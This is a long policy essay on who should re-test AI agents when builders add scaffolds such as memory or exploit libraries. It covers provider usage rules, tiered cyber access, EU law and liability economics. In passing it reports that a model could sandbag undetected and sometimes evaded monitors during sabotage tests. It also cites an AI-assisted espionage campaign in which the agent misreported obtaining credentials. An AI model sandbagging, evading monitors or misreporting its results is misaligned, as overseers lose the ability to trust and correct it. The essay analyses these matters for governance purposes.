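OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect in their current form on 20 November 2026. The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November, according to *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Marks & Clerk. Both policies mainly restrict what a model is used for, rather than the scaffold built around it. Under either policy, a builder doing authorised security work may add memory or a browser without telling anyone.

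For security work, the rules depend mainly on whether the system's owner has agreed. Anthropic bans finding or exploiting weaknesses without the owner's authorisation, but allows research, testing and tool development with it. OpenAI bans the "destruction, compromise, or breach of another's system or property". If the agent runs the same command on the utility's network and then on the neighbouring water company's, it is equally capable both times, but only the second use breaks the rules.

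Anthropic makes users responsible for the agents they build or deploy, including what those agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* (2026), a help page from March, gives examples of banned uses, such as installing backdoors without authorisation. OpenAI applies its general rules to agents and has no separate section on them. Marks & Clerk note that a company with a customer-facing product built on Anthropic's models may be exposed to its own users' conduct. This gives the builder a reason to put similar bans into its contract with the utility, but not much reason to measure how capable its agent has become.

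The rules are stricter if the utility lets the agent control its pumps. OpenAI bans automating high-stakes actions in critical infrastructure without human review. Anthropic requires a qualified person who can watch the equipment and stop it at any time. It also requires that the equipment itself, or a controller that doesn't depend on the model's output, enforce any limits on things like pressure. In August 2025, Anthropic's high-risk requirements covered only consumer-facing uses, but they now apply to anyone who uses its models to control dangerous equipment.

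A restriction can replace some re-testing if it works no matter how capable the agent is. A mechanical pressure valve, for example, works just as well when the agent gets a better scaffold. A software barrier is less dependable against an agent that is good at breaking into networks, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

Neither policy requires customers to test their agents for dangerous capabilities or to report new ones:

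| Question | OpenAI, from 20 November 2026 | Anthropic, from 12 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| May a builder sell a security agent? | Yes, if it isn't for malicious or abusive activity | Yes, for authorised work |
| May an agent control a utility's pumps? | With human review of high-stakes actions | With a person able to stop it and independent safety limits |
| May a customer try to get around safeguards? | No | Only with prior authorisation |
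| Must customers re-test their agents? | No | No, but users who connect hardware "should assess and understand" what could go wrong |
| Must customers report new capabilities? | No | No, but Anthropic asks for reports of harmful outputs |

The policies may even discourage testing. OpenAI bans both attempts to get around safeguards and "unsolicited safety testing", a term its policy doesn't define. But it allows model evaluation and benchmarking, which probably include ordinary capture-the-flag exercises.

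OpenAI used to know more about its customers' products. According to the policy's changelog, developers had to submit their applications for review until 2022. In October of that year, OpenAI stopped making them wait for approval, and in November it stopped requiring registration and turned to monitoring for violations. Under the old system, the provider in the running example would have heard of the rival's agent before it launched. Reviewing every application would take far more work today, but a provider could require registration only for agents with risky combinations of tools.

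### Graded access to GPT-6 Astra

A provider can enforce its rules partly by giving different customers different versions of a model. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026, two days after confirming that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Axios reported that a limited group of organisations would get Astra first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and developers would get it within days. The general version can review and patch code, but refuses tasks such as writing proof-of-concept exploits, which are working demonstrations of how to attack a flaw (Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026)).

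Only a small group of "alpha testers" received Astra's full cyber features. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name them.

By late November, OpenAI was offering three levels of access through Daybreak, its programme for trusted cybersecurity users:

| Level | Who can get it | How Astra behaves |
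|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary customers | Standard safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations doing defensive work | Standard safeguards, though some other models refuse less |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations with a separate approval | Fewer refusals, for work such as authorised penetration testing |

In September, OpenAI planned to extend Astra's advanced cyber features to Blue customers after the alpha testers. By late November, it was still working on this.

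Individuals who apply for Blue must verify their identity and sign in with a physical security key. Companies go through a "Know Your Business" identity check, and OpenAI then reviews whether they are suitable. Even after approval, the extra access stays off until an administrator enables it for particular users or projects.

OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* includes a trial request for an exploit for a known flaw, which lets the customer confirm that the access works. If the model complies, the customer learns that it now refuses less. The trial doesn't measure how much the customer's own scaffold adds to the model's capabilities.

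Identity checks can't prevent an approved customer from misusing the model, or stop someone with ordinary access from trying to get around its refusals. In OpenAI's tests of such attempts in cybersecurity, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who made twenty would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has further safeguards behind the refusals, but repeated attempts can still raise the chance of success, so it helps to watch accounts as well as individual requests. For accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, Astra refuses a broader range of cyber requests, and the monitoring uses more context.

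OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions whenever an outside customer runs it with tools. This system looks for unauthorised actions by the model itself and can stop a task automatically. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that the system has limits. In tests that pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning.

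### Who is left to re-test Astra

OpenAI measured what Astra could do before restricting it. This is the right order, because testers of the restricted version might have mistaken refusals for inability. The published results for exploit development came from a configuration with Daybreak Blue access, not the default one. In a test on a private set of 20 recent, serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, Astra also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

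Someone must still re-test whether the refusals and monitors work inside each new scaffold. Who has to do this depends on how the builder or the utility gets access.

If the builder sells an agent based on the standard version, OpenAI's safeguards remain in place, but the usage policy doesn't require the builder to check whether its scaffold weakens them. OpenAI hosts the model, so it's in the best position to notice a problem.

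The utility could instead obtain Red access and build an agent for its own security team. It would then have to stay within the approved scope, but wouldn't have to test what its scaffold adds. The approval is for the organisation and doesn't vet each employee's intentions, so if the disgruntled engineer is on the security team, he may be one of the approved users.

The builder can't use its own Daybreak access to sell an agent with fewer refusals, because OpenAI limits that access to internal work. To sell one, it would have to join a separate partner programme. Approved partners can use OpenAI's cyber models in security products and managed services, according to Pipeline. On its partner page, OpenAI describes a stage in which partners "build and validate" with help from its engineers, including help with safeguards and controls. Check Point, a security company in the programme, plans to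 start with tightly controlled defensive uses and expand as it validates protections against misuse (Channel Insider's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cyber Program with New Tools*).

The partner programme is the most promising of these arrangements for re-testing, since the provider and the builder work on the product together before its launch. They could run the provider's private attack tasks inside the finished scaffold, with the safeguards on and then off. OpenAI mentions validation in its description of the programme but doesn't promise this test. Outside the programme, re-testing the safeguards falls mostly to OpenAI, because none of its customers has agreed to do it and OpenAI's case for releasing Astra depends on those safeguards.

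### How exclusions shift duties in EU law

A ban can also remove the customer's right to help with re-testing. Under Article 25(2) of the EU AI Act, a company that makes another provider's system high-risk loses its right to that provider's help if the provider had clearly ruled out such a change.

Suppose the builder tells customers in its manual not to use the security agent to control equipment, and the utility connects it to the pumps anyway. Once the high-risk rules apply, the utility, as the new provider, will need a conformity assessment, but the builder won't have to help with it. The exclusion therefore leaves the assessment to the company that knows least about how the agent works. This may be fair to the builder, which warned its customer, but it makes a competent re-test less likely.

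The exclusion has to be clear, so a builder that advertised pump control and banned it in the small print would have a weak case. OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage policies probably don't count as exclusions either, because both allow many uses in areas such as employment and education if a qualified person reviews the results. Anthropic also says its policy doesn't categorically prohibit any industry.

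Article 25(2) also concerns AI systems, so an exclusion under it doesn't release the model's provider from its duties for the model. Those duties can pass to the builder under a different rule, in the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models. If the provider has clearly and unequivocally excluded its model from the EU market, including from systems meant for that market, a builder that still sells a system there that contains the model counts as the model's provider.

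For a model with systemic risk, the builder would then have to evaluate the model and reduce its risks, possibly without access to the weights or the provider's private tests, so a sensible builder would choose another model.

### Whether a broad ban is a cheap way out

A provider could try to avoid responsibility with a broad ban. It could forbid all "dangerous or untested" uses, keep selling to everyone and blame the customer when something goes wrong. Such a clause is easy to write and might help the provider in a contract dispute.

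Restricting use would help much less under the EU's Code of Practice, because signatories must match misuse actors in their tests, and those actors ignore bans. A ban might reduce the integrations a provider expects, and therefore the scaffolds it must match for ordinary use, but not if the provider knows that customers are ignoring the ban. The Product Liability Directive's test of reasonably foreseeable use has a similar effect.

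Enforcing a ban also costs a provider revenue. Excluding the EU means giving up a very large market, and banning security agents would turn away customers whom OpenAI is actively courting. Regulators can therefore use revenue as a rough test of whether a provider enforces its ban. If the provider still earns a lot of money from the banned use, the ban shouldn't count as a safeguard. The test is weaker for providers of free open-weight models, because they lose less by excluding a market.

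### Open weights, resellers and late discovery

Identity checks and account monitoring don't work for an open-weight model that people run themselves, which is why OpenAI's gpt-oss study assumed that an attacker would remove the safeguards. A licence can still influence companies with a reputation to lose, and a cloud service that hosts the model can enforce its own rules, but neither will stop an attacker who runs the model privately. Capabilities can also spread when somebody trains another model on the first one's outputs. One reason OpenAI gives for banning the use of its outputs to train competing models is that the new model may gain the capabilities without the safeguards.

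Resellers create a similar gap, because the provider may know the reseller but not the person using the model. Since 20 November, OpenAI has required prior approval for services that give third parties direct access to its models. Anthropic bans unauthorised resale. Customers who use Daybreak through Amazon's cloud service still need OpenAI's approval, so a provider can keep control of its riskiest features even when another company sells them.

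OpenAI's approval rule doesn't apply to an application just because a model powers its features, which presumably exempts most agent builders. But an agent that passes on its users' requests almost unchanged is hard to distinguish from a reseller.

Customers may also have good reasons not to want the provider to keep their data. OpenAI offers "Zero Data Retention", but API projects that use it generally need a separate safety-processing arrangement before they can access GPT-6 Cyber, one of its specialised security models.

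Even when monitoring detects misuse, it may do so too late to prevent harm. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, and estimated that AI had done 80 to 90% of the work. The attackers had built a scaffold around Claude Code, mostly with ordinary security-testing tools, and used it to target about thirty organisations. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it investigated, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. The attackers had succeeded against a small number of their targets.

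Anthropic's rules already banned such attacks, but the ban alone didn't prevent them. Without monitoring, the campaign might have continued for much longer. Monitoring also produced evidence about the agent's abilities under real conditions, including its failures. For example, Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work. Providers could use this evidence to improve their tests, but they get it only after a scaffold has been used in real attacks, and they can't tell from it how many other campaigns went unnoticed.

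A provider could estimate how much misuse it misses by having its own staff break the rules from ordinary accounts, using harmless practice targets, and recording how many attempts it stops and how quickly. If it stopped 30 out of 40, its estimate of *e* would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13 percentage points either way. It would have to repeat the test with the kinds of scaffold that builders sell, because attacks through those may be harder to detect than requests typed into a chat window.

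## Comparing the ways of dividing the work

Even with restrictions on use, somebody still has to find out what new scaffolds can do, and the other three options have gaps too. Five questions matter in comparing the four: who controls the change, who knows about it, who has the access to test it, who can test it most cheaply, and who is harmed if nobody tests it.

In the running example, the rival builder controls the change, because it chose to include an exploit library and can remove it. A provider that hosts the model can refuse to serve the agent, but only after it learns about the agent. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, thinks control should largely determine who is responsible. He argues that whoever receives something chooses whether to use it, so responsibility lies with the party farthest downstream. A model may propose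 a dangerous command, but nothing happens until the scaffold runs it. He concludes that the agent's owner is ultimately responsible, although he allows that negligence by others could change how blame is divided.

This works better for deciding who should have stopped an attack than who should have tested the agent. The utility is farther downstream than the builder or the provider, and it's the least able to measure what the agent can do.

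The knowledge needed for re-testing is split between the builder, who knows its scaffold, and the provider, who knows how close the model came to the danger level. Neumann and Singh point out that open weights don't solve this, because the software around an open model can remain a black box. They imagine an employee who tells a company's mental-health chatbot that he feels overwhelmed. One component adds his recent messages about deadlines, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and the company ends up with a formal report on him. Nobody could have predicted this by testing only the language model.

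The provider has the best access for testing, since builders usually lack the private test tasks and a version of the model that rarely refuses. It can also test common tools once for all builders. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly argue that some safeguards work more reliably inside the model than when every builder adds its own. If a builder adds a private exploit library, it probably takes the least work for the builder to give its finished agent to the provider to test.

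The neighbouring water company bears the harm, and it has no contract with any of the three companies that could have prevented it.

| Option | Control of the change | Knowledge of it | Access for testing | Cost | Exposure to the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case testing by the provider | Can only cut off access | Common additions, but not private ones | Good | Low for common tools, high for one builder's tools | Regulators' powers and some liability |
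| Duties on builders and deployers | Good | Good for the scaffold, poor for the safety margin | Poor | Low for simple screens, high for full tests | Liability, up to what the company owns |
| Usage restrictions | Depends on enforcement | Depends on monitoring | Involves no test | Low, but nobody measures the capability | Customers may lose access |
| Modification thresholds | Good, if the change crosses the threshold | Training compute reveals little about scaffolds | Often poor for the new provider | Low | Little, for changes below the threshold |

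Modification thresholds do worst in this case, because a scaffold can raise a score by tens of points without crossing one. California and New York attach duties mainly to large developers. Gardhouse and colleagues think this approach avoids some of the difficulty of classifying systems but may miss highly capable agents from smaller companies, such as the rival builder's.

### The least-cost avoider

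Economists who study accident law have a general answer to such questions, which is to hold liable the party who could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost, known as the "least-cost avoider". The idea goes back to Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar and judge. Pardolesi and Tassone explain in *Guido Calabresi on Torts* that he wanted the law to minimise the combined cost of accidents, precautions, spreading the losses, and running the legal system.

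In 2003, the Tribunal of Venice decided the case of a schoolgirl who was severely injured when she fell against the glass wall of a gym. The court held the education ministry liable, partly because the school was best placed to control the risk and pay for precautions such as unbreakable glass, while the girl could do nothing about it.

The school both controlled the glass and could replace it, but with an agent, the builder controls the scaffold while the provider can usually test it more cheaply. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972) offer a more precise criterion, asking who is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them "and to act on that decision once it is made".

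The builder should have to start the re-testing and pay for testing its unusual additions, because it can act and the provider may not know that there's anything to compare. The provider should have to run the test at a reasonable price or let an outside laboratory run it, because the builder can't make the comparison without the provider's tasks and baselines. If the provider had no such duty, it could refuse to help or charge whatever it liked, since nobody else can supply a version of a closed model with fewer safeguards.

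It also matters that both companies know in advance who has to do what. In *Least-Cost Avoidance*, Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007) study accidents that either of two parties could prevent alone. In one of their examples, somebody is drowning in a river and there is a bystander on each bank. If a court will later blame whichever bystander could have helped more easily, but neither knows how easily the other could help, each has a reason to hold back, because effort by either one protects both from liability. Both therefore do too little, which Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa call a "tragedy of common safety".

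Only one company needs to run a full test of an agent, since the builder needn't repeat a good test by the provider. The two companies are better placed than bystanders to agree on who does it because they have a contract, but a provider with thousands of customers on standard terms won't negotiate with each one. Other parts of the work depend on both companies. For example, the builder's own checks are more useful when the provider publishes the conditions it tested. The law therefore shouldn't make one company do everything.

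Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa propose two remedies: having a regulator fine anyone who breaks a rule of conduct, whether or not an accident follows, or letting a party that takes precautions recover the cost from the other party. They acknowledge that they assume an ideal regulator. Still, a fine for launching an agent without the required test is well suited to rare and very large harms because it can be imposed before a disaster happens.

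Writers who apply this reasoning to AI reach different conclusions. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) reports that researchers tend to identify developers as the least-cost avoiders, and that operators can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous or as developers' information advantage grows. This is a good argument against relying on the utility, but it doesn't settle much about a builder that writes the scaffold itself. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) favours joint liability for developers and deployers of continuously updated AI, including a duty to correct unlawful results. Developers couldn't pass this duty on to their customers by contract. But the paper puts liability first on a deployer that adapts an open system for a specific purpose. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that where several parties can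 each reduce the harm, any party that isn't exposed to liability will invest too little in prevention.

### How weak rules for builders can backfire

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which regulating builders but not providers can make products less safe.

Their model has a regulator, a general-purpose developer (the provider) and a specialist who adapts the technology (the builder). The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for one or both companies. The companies then agree how to share revenue. Next, the provider brings the technology to a safety level *β₀*, and the builder raises it to *β₁*. If either company withdraws because it would lose money, both earn nothing. In the simplest version, their profits are:

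provider: *δrβ₁* − *c₀β₀*²

builder: (1 − *δ*)*rβ₁* − *c₁*(*β₁* − *β₀*)²

Here *r* is the revenue from each unit of final safety, *δ* is the provider's share of it, and *c₀* and *c₁* determine how expensive safety is for each company. Because the contributions are squared, each additional unit of safety costs more than the last. Laufer and colleagues work through a case where *r*, *c₀* and *c₁* all equal 1. If the companies also split revenue equally, the formulas give these results:

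| Floors | Provider's contribution | Final safety | Provider's profit | Builder's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the builder only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.38 for the builder only | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.5 for the provider, 1 for the builder | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A floor of 0.49 for the builder slightly reduces safety, even though the product is already safer than that without any rules. The provider knows that the builder must reach 0.49 in any case, so it contributes nothing and leaves all the work to the builder. The provider then earns more, and the builder earns almost nothing. A floor of 0.38 reduces safety by almost a quarter. Below 0.375, the floor has no effect, because the provider earns more by contributing as before.

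Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the model, unless one company takes all the revenue, at least one floor below the unregulated level will backfire if it applies only to the builder. A floor at or above the unregulated level can't backfire.

With suitable floors for both companies, safety doubles and both earn more. A promise from the builder wouldn't have been enough. Once the provider had contributed 0.5, the builder would have earned more by stopping at 0.75 than by continuing to 1, so the provider would have expected it to break its word. Laufer and colleagues also simulated nearly 50,000 games in which the companies invest in performance as well as safety. They again found that some weak rules backfired and that some rules on both companies benefited both.

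The model is about investment in safety, not testing, and some of its assumptions don't fit the running example, so its exact numbers don't apply there. It assumes that the builder can only add safety, but a real scaffold can use up the provider's safety margin. It assumes that customers pay for every unit of safety, but the utility can't see whether anyone has tested its agent for attacks. It also assumes that the builder can make up for whatever the provider leaves out, which a builder without the right access can't do.

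If the law required builders to run a simple screen and required nothing of providers, a provider would probably have an incentive to cut back its own elicitation and justify this by citing the builders' screens. The EU's Code of Practice makes this harder by setting a minimum standard for the provider's tests. Lawmakers who add duties for builders should keep that standard.

### When it pays to test everyone

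An invented example shows how much testing is worth paying for. A provider has 300 builders, and 6 of them, nobody knows which, have scaffolds that exceed the tested conditions and push the model past the danger level. A full re-test costs €200,000 per agent, so testing all 300 costs €60 million.

A quick screen costs €5,000 per agent, or €1.5 million for all of them. If it flags 15 agents, full tests of those cost another €3 million, bringing the total to €4.5 million. Assume for simplicity that a full test never misses. If the screen catches 80% of the dangerous scaffolds, this approach finds about five of the six and misses about one (1.2 on average).

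Which policy is best depends on the expected harm from each dangerous scaffold that goes unnoticed. The total costs, in millions of euros, are:

| Expected harm per missed scaffold | No testing | Screen, then test the 15 flagged | Full tests for all | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 5.1 | 60 | No testing |
| 20 | 120 | 28.5 | 60 | Screening |
| 100 | 600 | 124.5 | 60 | Full tests |

Screening becomes better than no testing when the expected harm from a missed scaffold reaches about €0.9 million, and full tests become better than screening at about €46 million. Expected harm takes into account the chance that nobody misuses the scaffold. If only one missed scaffold in a hundred leads to an attack, that attack would have to cause more than about €4.6 billion in damage to justify full tests for everyone. One of OpenAI's two definitions of severe harm starts below that figure, at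 $1 billion, and the other starts above it, at hundreds of billions of dollars.

Before requiring full tests for everyone, a regulator should see whether it can improve the screen. Suppose a better screen costs €10,000, flags 30 agents and catches 95% of the dangerous scaffolds. Screening and follow-up tests cost €9 million, and the expected number of misses falls to 0.3. If each miss costs €100 million, the expected total is €39 million, which is less than the cost of testing everyone. Full tests for everyone would be worthwhile only if each miss cost more than €170 million.

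Builders won't necessarily choose the cheapest policy for society. A small builder with €2 million to lose has a 2% chance of being one of the six and, if it is, a 1% chance that its scaffold leads to an attack. Its expected loss is €400, however much damage the attack does, so it saves money by skipping even the €5,000 screen. Liability alone therefore won't make enough small companies screen their agents, and somebody has to make screening a condition of sale.

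### A shared arrangement

These results favour dividing the work by step. One workable version would be:

1. The provider publishes its tested conditions, including the types of scaffold, tools and memory, the number of attempts, the computing budget and the date of the tests.
2. Before launch, the builder declares whether its agent lies within those conditions. An agent with an untested kind of tool or a larger budget doesn't.
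3. If the agent lies outside the conditions, the builder runs a standard screen.
4. If the agent scores too high, or refuses so often that the score means little, the builder sends it to the provider or an independent evaluator. Whoever tests it gets the private tasks and a version of the model that rarely refuses.
5. The provider updates its tested conditions and safety margin with the result, so that the next builder doesn't rely on an old score.

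A capability trigger is circular because the agent must be tested to find out whether it needs testing. A written list avoids this problem, since the builder can compare its agent with the list before anyone has measured anything. If the agent departs from the list, it gets a quick test, followed by a more extensive one only if the result is worrying.

The provider would pay for testing additions that many customers use, such as browsers and long-term memory. A builder would pay for testing its own unusual tools. If the builder's test showed that the provider's original claim was wrong, the builder could recover the cost from the provider, as Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa suggest for precautions that benefit both parties.

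The arrangement needs a deadline because a provider could otherwise delay a competitor's product by testing slowly. If the provider missed the deadline, the builder could go to an independent evaluator, and the provider would have to give that evaluator access. The agent would stay off the market in the meantime.

In the EU, signatories to the Code already give the AI Office a list of conditions that would undermine their case. They could give builders a shorter version of that list without running any new tests.

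### The two security agents

Suppose the provider in the running example publishes that it tested the model with code execution and a browser, but without memory between sessions or ready-made exploits. Both builders' agents keep notes between sessions, so both builders declare that their agents are outside the tested conditions.

Each then runs the fifty-task screen described earlier, with the 30% threshold. The rival's agent will almost certainly need a full test, and the first builder's probably will too. If so, the full test will show that the first builder's agent is below the danger level, and that builder will have lost about a month and some money testing an acceptable product.

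The full test of the rival's agent confirms the problem before the utility can buy the agent. The rival could remove the exploit library and have the agent tested again. Or it could keep the library and sell only to vetted customers, with monitoring that the provider has tested inside this scaffold.

The result also affects the provider, which can no longer claim that its model is unable to carry out the attack, because an attacker could assemble a similar library. Even if the rival never launches, the provider has to rely on its safeguards to justify keeping the model on the market.

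None of the four options would have worked as well alone. The provider's tests would have reached only 22%. The rival could have run a screen, but without the provider's danger level it wouldn't have known what its score meant. A ban on exploit libraries would have depended on the provider noticing one. No compute threshold would have applied.

The arrangement has two weaknesses here. The utility could add an exploit library after buying the first builder's agent, so the builder would have to list the extensions it permits and require the utility to ask before adding others. The disgruntled engineer could also write a scaffold at home without declaring it. The provider therefore still needs to do worst-case testing, and the builders' declarations cover what the provider couldn't foresee.

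### Objections

Publishing a list of tested conditions might help attackers a little. If the provider says it tested without memory, for example, an attacker learns that memory is worth trying. But general categories would add little to what capable attackers know, since they try such things anyway. The group that built a scaffold around Claude Code in 2025 did so without any list. Specific instructions would help attackers more, so the provider shouldn't publish which exploit library raised the score to 47%. It could share such details, and perhaps the danger level itself, only with evaluators and identified builders under a confidentiality agreement. Some honest builders would then know less than they'd like, which seems acceptable.

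Builders may also make false declarations. A builder who lies can save up to €200,000 and avoid a month's delay. If auditors check one builder in ten and always detect a lie, the fine has to exceed €2 million to make lying unprofitable, even ignoring the value of the extra month. A small company might not be able to pay that much, but a provider that hosts the model can also compare declarations with its logs and suspend a builder's access. The provider can do neither with open-weight models, so the arrangement is much weaker for those models.

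Builders may make honest mistakes more often than they lie. A builder may not know that a supplier has improved one of the agent's tools. Neumann and Singh point out that some agents may look for suitable tools while running, in which case the builder can't list them all in advance. The builder would then have to declare a limit, such as a fixed catalogue of permitted tools, and design the scaffold to enforce it.

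The hardest objection to answer is that shared duties may leave nobody accountable. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many-hands problem", in which control, knowledge and responsibility for an agent are so fragmented that no participant sees the whole risk or answers for it. They criticise the AI Act for assuming that downstream companies can manage risks using what upstream companies disclose, when the downstream companies may lack timely information and the technical means to monitor or override the agent. Suppliers of outside tools may have no role under the Act, even though their tools can be central to what an agent can do. Reed and colleagues note that several companies may adapt the same model, one after another or in parallel, so the chain can also be longer than in the running example.

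This is a serious problem when the companies are jointly responsible for "safety", but less so when one named company is responsible for each step. The provider would be responsible for the accuracy of the tested conditions and for giving evaluators access. The builder whose name is on the finished agent would be responsible for the declaration, including any tools it bought from others, and for launching without a required test. A regulator could fine either company for its own failure without first working out who caused an accident.

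Victims shouldn't have to work out which company was responsible either. If the provider and the builder were jointly liable, the water company could claim its full loss from whichever could pay, and the provider and builder could then argue about their shares. A contract between them could settle those shares but couldn't remove the water company's claim.

Some risks would still be nobody's responsibility, especially those that arise when agents from different companies interact. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that governing these risks takes information no single company can obtain, and suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool what companies already report. Declarations from builders would make the pooled information more useful by showing which combinations of tools are becoming common.

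The AI Office may struggle to do much with them. It reportedly had 125 staff in late 2025, only some of whom work on general-purpose models. Gardhouse and colleagues report that its senior technical staff earn a base salary of $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute and $200,000 to $340,000 for technical roles at METR. They also say it is unclear where the AI Office would get the computing power for its own evaluations. It would probably do better to check declarations and approve independent evaluators than to test hundreds of agents itself.
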